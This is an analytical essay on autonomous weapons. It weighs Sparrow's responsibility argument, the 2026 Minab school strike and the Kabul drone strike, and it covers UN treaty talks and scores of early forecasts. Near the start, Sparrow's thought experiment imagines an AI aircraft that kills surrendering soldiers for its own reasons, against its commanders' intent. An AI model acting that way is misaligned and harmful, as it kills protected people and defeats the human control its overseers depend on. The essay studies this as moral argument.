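Secrecy also makes it harder to find out who is to blame when a strike kills the wrong people. Sparrow went further in "Killer Robots" and argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by a truly autonomous weapon, even if every fact about it were public. This is a moral argument, not a forecast, so the passage of time can't prove it right or wrong, but events can test some of its assumptions about machines and armies.

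### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagined an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine understands what it is doing. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wants revenge for other robots. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked who should stand trial instead, and his answer has five steps:

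1. A war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. We owe our enemies and their families at least that much, and without it nobody could prosecute war crimes.
2. The programmers can't answer for this killing. They built a machine that learns from experience, so they could neither predict nor control its choice. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
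3. The commander can't answer for it either. Her orders influenced the machine but did not determine what it did, so punishing her would be unfair.
4. Nobody can punish the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer. If a robot could suffer in the way that matters, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.
5. No other candidate is left, so using such a weapon is wrong.

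In the first step of his argument, Sparrow accepted that some deaths in war are nobody's fault, and objected only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. In the second step, he didn't excuse programmers who were negligent.

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that act for reasons of their own. He thought a weapon that is merely unpredictable might be similar enough to long-range artillery for the same rule of responsibility to apply. An officer who orders the guns to fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and she is responsible for the people they kill. On that view, commanders are responsible for every weapon known to be in use in 2026, including the Russian drones that seem to pick some of their own targets. People sent the drone in Zaporizhzhia to the petrol station, though it may have chosen the propane tanks there itself.

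### Child soldiers, bridges and commanders

Sparrow compared future robots to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to bear the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, used this comparison to argue against him. They agreed that a killing can leave nobody fully responsible. When two ten-year-olds murdered the British toddler James Bulger in 1993, the boys were too young, and their parents presumably could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is clearly responsible for what those children did. They argued that anyone who gives a dangerous task to someone unfit to do it is negligent and answers for the result, and that the same would be true of an army that sent out a robot with nearly, but not quite, enough judgement.

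This is a good reply if the commander knew, or should have known, that the robot was unfit for the task, but it is weaker if the robot passed every reasonable test and then killed prisoners.

Simpson and Müller dealt with failures that remain after proper testing by borrowing the engineering idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system must be given its cost, its value and who would suffer if it failed. Suppose a bridge has to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton lorry brings it down, the driver is responsible. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Regulators could set a similar standard for weapons, engineers could build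 to it and commanders could keep to the conditions it covers. A few deaths would still be nobody's fault, but Simpson and Müller did not think that made the weapon wrong to use.

A single failure may not show whether a system meets its standard. One of Simpson and Müller's examples is mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. If regulators accept hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, a doctor can't tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug is within the limit. The same applies to software that sometimes mistakes a civilian for a soldier. Their reply therefore works only if someone measures the error rate, and there seems to be no independent public figure for any AI-guided weapon in Ukraine. Patients also take the drug for their own benefit, while civilians under a drone bear a risk for someone else's benefit. Simpson and Müller recognised this difficulty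 and concluded that the central question was whether robots would redistribute the risks of war fairly.

Lawyers often point instead to command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to robots because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and the law does not treat a machine as capable of committing one. Prosecutors could still charge a commander over her own decision to use the weapon, but they would have to prove what she knew about it.

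Sparrow changed the emphasis of his case in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He conceded that the argument for letting machines choose targets, at least in restricted settings, was stronger than critics had admitted. His main objection became that such weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. He acknowledged that the strongest form of this objection holds only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool that a person kills with, what counts as disrespect is largely a matter of convention. He still supported a ban, but both versions of his argument apply most strongly to a kind of machine that nobody has built.

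### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). In early reports, the death toll was at least 175.

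The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, explains that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and had its own entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. Commercial satellite images showed all of this, but the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, reportedly used that listing to produce coordinates for the missiles without checking it against newer images.

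An analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst's program had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late. Commanders can also ask for a check on the intelligence behind a target, but the check is optional and it isn't clear whether anyone requested it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

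American forces planned the bombing with the Maven Smart System, an AI system that came out of Project Maven and is made by Palantir. Staff can use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging on a screen, which turns hours or days of work into minutes (Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the system helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's AI model Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly that many targets on the first day. No public evidence shows that either program suggested the school as a target.

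American officials have said little about the software. President Trump first blamed Iran, which is not known to have Tomahawks. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "we never target civilians", and Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a part, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Unnamed officials told reporters that an AI error was unlikely, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). By November, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence,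 ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, O'Connor writes.

These accounts can be reconciled. The wrong label came from a human record, but software could have passed it on and made it look more trustworthy, as Just Security suggests. Maven's known weakness at recognising objects probably mattered less, because the building was already on a list and nobody needed a program to recognise it. Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

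Speed is a more common explanation, but a rush on the first day of the war can't explain why nobody had corrected the school's record in the previous decade. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had helped raise Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while people's ability to cross-check was "quietly eroding". The school, however, was a fixed target on an old list, and analysts had reviewed it several times before the war.

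The military opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, and it has announced no punishments.

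The UN investigators went further in September, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes their conclusion that it had acted with "recklessness" and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". He also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building, meaning that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, not that anyone knew children were inside. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The investigators cannot put anyone on trial.

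Before the UN report, Just Security had argued that a war crimes conviction was unlikely, because the treaty behind the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Some authorities on the law of war think recklessness can be enough, so the disagreement is about the law as well as what happened in Minab. Just Security called a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show only that a service member had a duty to check the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it. They would still need to identify that person, and an analyst, the managers of two databases, targeting officers, military lawyers and a commander may each have done part of the job.

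### Kabul and other mistaken strikes

The inquiry into an American drone strike in Kabul ended without anyone being punished. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Reaper drone fired a missile at a car driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Operators had followed him for about eight hours and mistaken his water containers for explosives. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted its mistake more than two weeks later, after The New York Times had investigated.

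The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found that a child was visible on video two minutes before the missile launch, though he thought a crew could easily have missed the child. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. He left any discipline to commanders. Two generals recommended no punishments, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted their advice that December.

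Mistaken strikes from crewed aircraft have sometimes led to penalties, though not to criminal convictions:

| Strike | Killed | Weapon | Penalties announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | Crewed bomber | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six |
| Hospital, Kunduz, 2015 | At least 42 | Crewed gunship | The military disciplined 16 people |
| Aid worker's car, Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Drone | None |
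| School, Minab, 2026 | 157 | Cruise missiles | None by late November 2026 |

Four well-known cases are too few to show that armies are more lenient about unmanned weapons. Belgrade is the closest match to Minab because the attackers there reportedly relied on an outdated map, an error that didn't require AI either.

In Kabul, investigators knew who had watched the car and who had authorised the missile. Senior officers could have punished them but decided not to. Sparrow was worried about a killing for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Kabul was not such a case and, from what we know, neither was Minab. The failure in these cases is that people make the decisions and their own institution judges whether they did anything wrong.

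The law contributes to this failure. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) accepts that criminal courts should punish only people who acted wilfully, but points out that this creates a loophole for accidents. Victims of accidents also have no general right to compensation, which she has long argued they should have. She also thinks the Pentagon could have prevented the Minab strike. Under President Biden, it had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, partly because a study of more than 2,000 incidents had attributed half of those in Afghanistan to misidentification. Hegseth eliminated the posts. Larry Lewis, who had compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine had decided.

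Both strikes weaken the case for human approval as a safeguard. If a person approves each attack, investigators have someone to question, but there is no guarantee that anyone will be held to account. Sparrow saw part of this problem when he asked whether fighter pilots who rely on a computer to mark aircraft as friend or foe would still be responsible if the computer was wrong.

Something similar had already happened in 1988, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Crootof, the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew believed it despite contrary data. O'Connor writes that investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Both accounts can be true, but an officer has a better excuse for trusting what a screen showed than for misreading a map. If Maven did make the old label look recently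 checked, the officers who approved the Minab strike have the same excuse.

### Grading an argument

An argument like Sparrow's has to be graded on its premises, rather than on whether something happened by a certain date. A grader should write the argument out in steps, check whether the conclusion follows, and sort the premises into factual and moral ones. The factual premises can be graded like any other factual claim. The grader can test a moral premise by applying it to other cases and seeing whether the results are acceptable, as Simpson and Müller did with Kony.

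Events can do little to confirm or refute Sparrow's argument. Anyone who cites Minab as proof that he was right needs to show that a machine made the decisive choice, which nobody has done.

| Part of Sparrow's case | Kind of claim | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| A just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it | Moral | No mark |
| Some weapons will act on reasons of their own | Factual | Cannot yet be tested |
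| Neither programmers nor commanders could fairly answer for such a weapon | Moral | No mark |
| For the foreseeable future, nobody will be able to hold machines responsible | Partly factual | 1 so far |
| For now, human approval avoids the problem: someone could answer for each attack | Factual | 1 |
| For now, human approval avoids the problem: someone does answer for wrongful attacks | Factual | 0 |
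| Reliance on AI can blur responsibility even when a person decides | Partly factual | Cannot yet be tested |

The two rows on human approval use a strict and a loose reading of the same sentence. The strict reading is closer to what Sparrow wrote, but many people who want a human in the loop are hoping for the loose one. The last row could change if the Pentagon publishes its findings on Minab, which should show what the officers saw on their screens before they approved the strike.

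## Calls for law before the weapons spread

Several critics wanted governments to write new law before armed robots became common. In his 2007 Guardian article, Sharkey called for international legislation "before it is too late", as he expected the weapons to creep into common use first. A 2009 article in the academic journal Contemporary Security Policy raised the same concern, predicting that armed robots would spread quickly and might replace most human soldiers within one or two decades. But it argued that an outright ban was unlikely to succeed and might not be desirable, and favored banning particular offensive types and making special provisions for defensive ones.

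### From a mission statement to the United Nations

In 2009, the founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed in their mission statement only that states discuss armed robots and consider a rule against letting machines decide to kill people. A year later, their Berlin Statement called such decisions by machines "unacceptable". ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay by someone who helped prepare the Berlin Statement, explains that the change was deliberate because the committee wanted to declare a new principle.

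Governments paid little attention until larger organisations took up the cause. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, called for a ban in April 2011. Human Rights Watch published the report *Losing Humanity* in November 2012 and launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with other groups in April 2013. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, Alston's successor as the UN's investigator of unlawful executions, proposed a moratorium. Twenty states responded, in what E-International Relations describes as the first exchange on the subject in a diplomatic forum. By November, states had agreed to meet informally under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and 87 countries attended the meeting in May 2014.

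The Convention is a 1980 treaty whose members can add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, but they have not adopted a protocol on a new subject since 2003. In 2016 they set up a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. The UN (2022) and UN (2025) documents give the group's earlier tasks, and the last row gives the task that states agreed in November 2026.

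| Year | The group's task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments that disagreed about which to adopt could accept the same sentence. The Dutch government, whose diplomat chaired the group from 2024, called the 2023 wording "a carefully crafted formula".

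The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote but cannot oblige states to negotiate. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the Convention's members to "advance to negotiations" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The American vote may have changed because the request was stronger, as well as because the government was different,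 since the 2023 resolution had mainly asked for a report on states' views.

### Geneva, 16 to 21 November 2026

The decision was up to the Convention's 128 members, who met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, urged them to negotiate binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026)). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on its side, but the title of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* overstates their support. Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one.

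The rival plans, as set out by 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, differed in timing as well as legal force:

| Plan | Outcome | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
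| Peruvian committee chair | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on Monday, and members never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then gave up one phrase after another. Under the text at about two in the morning, the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

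Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. The official final document doesn't name the states that objected. But Russia and the United States had openly opposed negotiations, and both had voted against them three weeks earlier.

Under the adopted mandate, the experts must draft an instrument "without prejudging its nature" that sets out how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. They will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. They meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Their 2028 report to the Convention's members must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol, but members are not required to have a treaty by then.

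The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ministry has a point, because the experts now have to write a whole instrument instead of a list of elements, but getting that far took ten years from the founding of the expert group.

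### Why 98 states could not get a treaty

Under the consensus rule, any member can block a decision by objecting, so the conference could adopt only a text that every member preferred to having none. The experts must also agree on their 2028 report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

Russia and the United States both have military reasons to object to a ban. A drone that finds its own target can keep working when jamming cuts off its pilot, and Russia already seems to have such drones. The United States argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that voluntary guidance is easier to update as technology changes. A government may also doubt that its rivals would obey a ban. Inspectors can count landmines, but a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous weapon without changing how it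 looks.

Disagreement over definitions slowed the talks for years, partly because every exception benefits some armies more than others. Even the ICRAC essay, which argued for a ban, accepted that a treaty would have to exempt guns such as the Phalanx when they defend people against incoming missiles. Such exceptions can become very detailed. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself.

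Definitions no longer seem to be the main obstacle. The experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, with the caveat that nothing was agreed until everything was. The experts adopted a similar description on 4 September 2026. It leaves out weapons when the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, which would exclude most of the guided FPV drones in Ukraine. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", which suggests that the wording may hide remaining disputes. Still, the members of the Convention endorsed the description in November but could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it.

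Treaty supporters could negotiate outside the Convention, as they have with other weapons. In 2006, according to a UN record, Austria's ambassador regretted that five years of work under the Convention had failed to produce a protocol on anti-vehicle mines. Members couldn't agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions that year either, so Norway started separate talks, which produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Countries can also leave treaties they have joined, and five that border Russia have left the 1997 landmine treaty since late 2025.

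Many governments put up with the consensus rule because of the same dilemma. In a 2024 statement, Japan stressed the importance of including the countries with the most advanced technology. A treaty without them could pass more easily, but it would restrict only the armies of countries that joined. The weak mandate keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, where each has a veto.

The United States has been more willing to make a general promise. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Neither government's written statements after the talks included that agreement. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to human control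 over the use of nuclear weapons, which the White House published. The wording Bessent reported is too vague to rule out much, because a person who launches a drone towards a town and lets it choose a building is "involved" in the attack.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia says the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States says nobody has shown that new legal limits are needed. The rules of discrimination and proportionality apply to every attack, whatever controls the weapon, so an army that sends a drone to attack anyone the drone finds in an inhabited town is already breaking the law. New rules would also have done little to protect the people of Kherson, where Russian commanders had a policy of attacking civilians, which was already a crime.

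Most governments at the conference replied that these laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose users cannot predict their behaviour, and to restrict the rest. Existing law does not ban either of the first two kinds as a class. According to the Japanese report, a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support among the experts, but their final text left it out.

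The ICRAC essay explains how a commander might lawfully use an autonomous weapon under the present rules. The Geneva Conventions require "parties to the conflict" to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times. A commander could argue that she did so when she decided where to send the weapon, and that she accepted a known risk of error, as she would with human troops. Her judgement of proportionality, meaning what harm is excessive, rests largely on earlier cases, which programmers might put in a database. A robot that recognises armed people could even be safer than the alternative if that is a 500-pound bomb on the roof of a house. The essay still argues that machines should not decide to kill, however accurate they become.

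So at least some supporters of a ban agree with its opponents that present law permits these weapons in some circumstances, but they disagree about whether it should. Someone mainly concerned about civilian deaths might reasonably prefer better testing and more prosecutions to a treaty, but anyone who thinks that machines should never decide to kill needs a new rule, because no existing rule forbids it.

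A specific ban would also be easier to apply after an attack. The Minab investigators had to judge how reckless the people involved had been. Under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, they would only need to show that someone had used one, though the proof would often depend on software recovered from wreckage.

### Whether the warnings changed anything

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive appeared five months before the campaign began and a couple of days after *Losing Humanity*, too soon for the report to have caused it. The academic warnings of the previous decade might have influenced it, but so might the Pentagon's own worries about accidents.

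The directive is also weaker than its best-known phrase suggests. It leaves "appropriate" undefined and lets senior officials approve weapons that depart from its general rules. The Pentagon revised it in 2023 and kept the phrase. The directive is not publicly known to have stopped any weapon.

There is better evidence that campaigners put the subject on the UN's agenda. States had largely ignored it for years, yet within seven months of the campaign's launch they agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on it. No new weapon appeared in those months that would explain their interest. Altmann had also wanted limits on remote-controlled armed drones, but no campaign of similar size took up that idea, and the Convention's members have never held comparable talks about it. The comparison is imperfect, because several powerful states were already using such drones and would have resisted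 limits more strongly. E-International Relations, which credits the campaigners, is plainly sympathetic to them, but its explanation fits the dates well.

An effect on the weapons themselves is much harder to find. Japan says it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but there is no sign that it would otherwise have done so. Ukrainian forces still leave most targeting decisions to people, but unreliable software is enough to explain that. The most convincing evidence would be records of a government that rejected a working autonomous weapon because of the legal or moral objections. Researchers could also compare similar armies in countries with different policies. Counting which states buy such weapons would prove little, because those that support a treaty tend to have less use for them already.

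Sharkey's forecast was part of a warning about what would happen without the law he wanted. Governments held talks but did not adopt that law, so the forecast can be graded as an ordinary prediction. If the campaign did delay autonomous weapons, his forecast looks slightly less accurate than it would have without the campaign.

| Claim | Reading | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey: the weapons will come into common use before international law restricts them | Strict | 0.5 | No mark |
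| | Lenient | 1 | No mark |
| 2009 article: use of armed robots will grow rapidly in the next decade | Either | 1 | 1 |
| 2009 article: robots could largely replace soldiers within one or two decades | Either | Cannot yet be tested | Cannot yet be tested |
| 2009 article: an outright ban is unlikely to succeed | Either | 1 so far | No mark |

Sharkey's claim can be read strictly, as covering only weapons that choose their own targets, or leniently, as covering any armed robot. A few kinds of weapons probably do choose their own targets, and no treaty restricts them, but they are not yet common. The claim about replacing soldiers has until 2029 to come true, but it is likely to fail because both armies in Ukraine still depend on hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

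The article's doubts about a ban were right, but this was fairly easy to predict because the most powerful armies rarely give up a weapon they expect to need. Its preference for limits on particular types of weapon was a recommendation, so it can't be scored as a prediction. The Red Cross now asks for similar limits, but states have not agreed to those either.

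## What separated the accurate warnings from the overstated ones

The table below covers 24 forecasts made between 2000 and 2010. Sharkey's claim about telling friend from foe and Arkin's claim about outdoing soldiers take two rows each, because recognising objects and judging people turned out to be very different tasks. Where strict and lenient readings lead to different marks, the strict mark comes first. A question mark means the forecast cannot yet be tested, and a dash means there was nothing to grade.

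| Claim | Author and year | What | When | How much | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 | US Congress, 2000 | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 | 0 | – | Armed drones came, but none that could get past air defences |
| A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 | US Congress, 2000 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 / ? | – | Ground robots came about a decade late, in Ukraine |
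| "Robot army" ready by 2012 | US Army plan, cited by Sparrow, 2007 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009 |
| Gradual move to machine decisions by 2047 | US Air Force, 2009 | ? | ? | ? | – | 21 years remain |
| GPS drone with autopilot for about £250 | Sharkey, 2008 | 1 | ? | 0 / 1 | – | About right for an unarmed drone |
| Robot weapons easy to copy, arms race beginning | Sharkey, 2008 | 1 | 0 / 0.5 | – | 0 / 0.5 | The race came later and drew on hobby technology |
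| Robots replace the suicide bomber | Sharkey, 2008 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.5 | – | 0 / 1 | Armed groups use drones, but rarely as a substitute |
| Robots decide whom to kill | Sharkey, 2007 | 0.5 / 1 | – | – | 0.5 | A few kinds of drone probably do |
| Human approval holds in the short to medium term | Sparrow, 2007 | 1 | 1 | – | – | People still direct most attacks |
| Armies then let machines choose targets | Sparrow, 2007 | 0.5 | – | – | 1 | Jamming gave them a reason he had named |
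| People can no longer direct their weapons | Adams, 2001 | 0.5 / 1 | 0 / 0.5 | – | 0 / 0.5 | Jamming mattered more than speed |
| Telling friend from foe at least 50 years away: objects | Sharkey, 2009 | – | 0 | – | 0 | Software learned to recognise vehicles within 17 years |
| The same: people | Sharkey, 2009 | – | ? | – | ? | Not due until 2059 |
| Robots outdo soldiers: recognising objects | Arkin, 2007–2010 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.5 | True in favourable conditions |
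| The same: judging people and proportionality | Arkin, 2007–2010 | ? | – | – | ? | Nobody has made the comparison |
| Remote operators kill more readily | Sparrow, 2009; Alston, 2010 | ? / 1 | – | – | ? | Some do, but distance may not be why |
| Governments become readier to use force | Asaro, 2008; Sparrow, 2009 | ? / 1 | – | ? | ? / 0.5 | Strikes multiplied, but full-scale wars are no test yet |
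| Accidental war becomes likelier | Sparrow, 2009 | ? / 1 | – | – | ? / 1 | More dangerous encounters, no accidental war |
| Some weapons will act on reasons of their own | Sparrow, 2007 | ? | – | – | – | Nobody has built one |
| Nobody will be able to hold machines responsible | Sparrow, 2007 | 1 | – | – | – | True so far |
| Human approval leaves someone to answer for an attack | Sparrow, 2007 | 1 / 0 | – | – | – | Someone could answer, but often nobody does |
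| Reliance on AI blurs responsibility | Sparrow, 2007 | ? | – | – | – | The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab |
| Weapons in common use before law restricts them | Sharkey, 2007 | 0.5 / 1 | – | – | – | No treaty, but autonomous weapons are still uncommon |
| Rapid growth in armed robots within a decade | *Contemporary Security Policy* article, 2009 | 1 | 1 | – | – | Armed drones spread quickly |
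| Robots largely replace soldiers in one or two decades | The same article | ? | ? | – | – | Due by 2029 |
| An outright ban is unlikely to succeed | The same article | 1 | – | – | – | No ban so far |
| Sixty strikes killed 14 al-Qaeda members and 687 civilians | Pakistani press, 2009 | 0.5 | – | 0 | – | Civilian deaths two to four times too high |

The casualty figure in the last row described the past, so the averages leave it out.

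### The averages and how far they move

| Part of the claim | Strict average | Lenient average |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen | 0.59 (16 marks) | 0.82 (19 marks) |
| When | 0.22 (9 marks) | 0.50 (9 marks) |
| How much | 0 (4 marks) | 0.33 (3 marks) |
| Cause | 0.29 (7 marks) | 0.61 (9 marks) |

The forecasters were better at predicting what would happen than when or why. Too few predictions about quantity were scored to conclude much from them, and most of those were US government goals.

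One claim, that human approval leaves someone accountable for an attack, scores lower on the lenient reading. The forecasters' average score for predicting what would happen would be 0.53 if every choice between readings went against them and 0.87 if every choice went in their favor.

Four of the half marks depend on Ukrainian officials' reports that some drones choose their own targets. If a reader distrusted those reports and excluded the four marks, the strict average would rise slightly, to 0.63. Independent proof that such drones are common would raise it to 0.72.

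The choice of claims affects the averages about as much as the grading does. Without the three official goals that have come due, the averages for what would happen rise to 0.73 under strict grading and 0.88 under lenient grading. Four of the claims predicted that things would stay much the same: people would keep approving attacks for a while, someone could still be held responsible for them, nobody would hold a machine responsible, and states would not agree on a ban. Without those four, the strict average drops to 0.46, while the lenient one is still 0.83. So under strict grading, much of the forecasters' success came from expecting little change.

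### Falling costs and incentives against schedules

Six claims relied mainly on falling costs or on somebody's incentives. Four were Sharkey's, about cheap drones, copying, suicide bombers and robots that decide whom to kill. The other two were Sparrow's claim about armies letting machines choose targets and the claim about governments' readiness to use force. For what would happen, the six claims average 0.60 on the strict reading and 0.92 on the lenient one. The three official timetables average 0 on the strict reading and 0.50 on the lenient one.

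The timetables' poor record is the clearest difference in the table, but it is based on only three claims. Three marks picked at random from the sixteen strict ones would all be zeros only 0.7 percent of the time. Under the lenient marking, three random picks would do as badly as the timetables about 11 percent of the time. Even the 0.7 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known and two of the three timetables depended on the same Army programme.

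One plausible reason for the difference is that forecasts based on incentives did not depend on a single programme. When Gates cancelled the Army's vehicles, every forecast tied to them failed. But any army or armed group can act on an incentive, so Sharkey's claim that robot weapons would be easy to copy could come true in Ukraine even after American programmes had stalled. Because such claims can come true in more ways, they are also easier to get right.

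The incentive Sparrow described was competition between countries. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016) quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, as saying that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would have to decide how to compete.

Incentives were less useful for predicting what people would stop doing. Drones let armed groups attack without losing a volunteer, but groups that used suicide bombers had reasons for using them other than a lack of guided weapons.

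### Directions, dates and "not for decades"

Eight claims have scores for both what they predicted would happen and when. They average 0.44 for the event and 0.25 for the timing on the strict reading, and 0.81 and 0.56 on the lenient one. The timing scores are lower partly because a claim can't be right about when an event happened if it never did.

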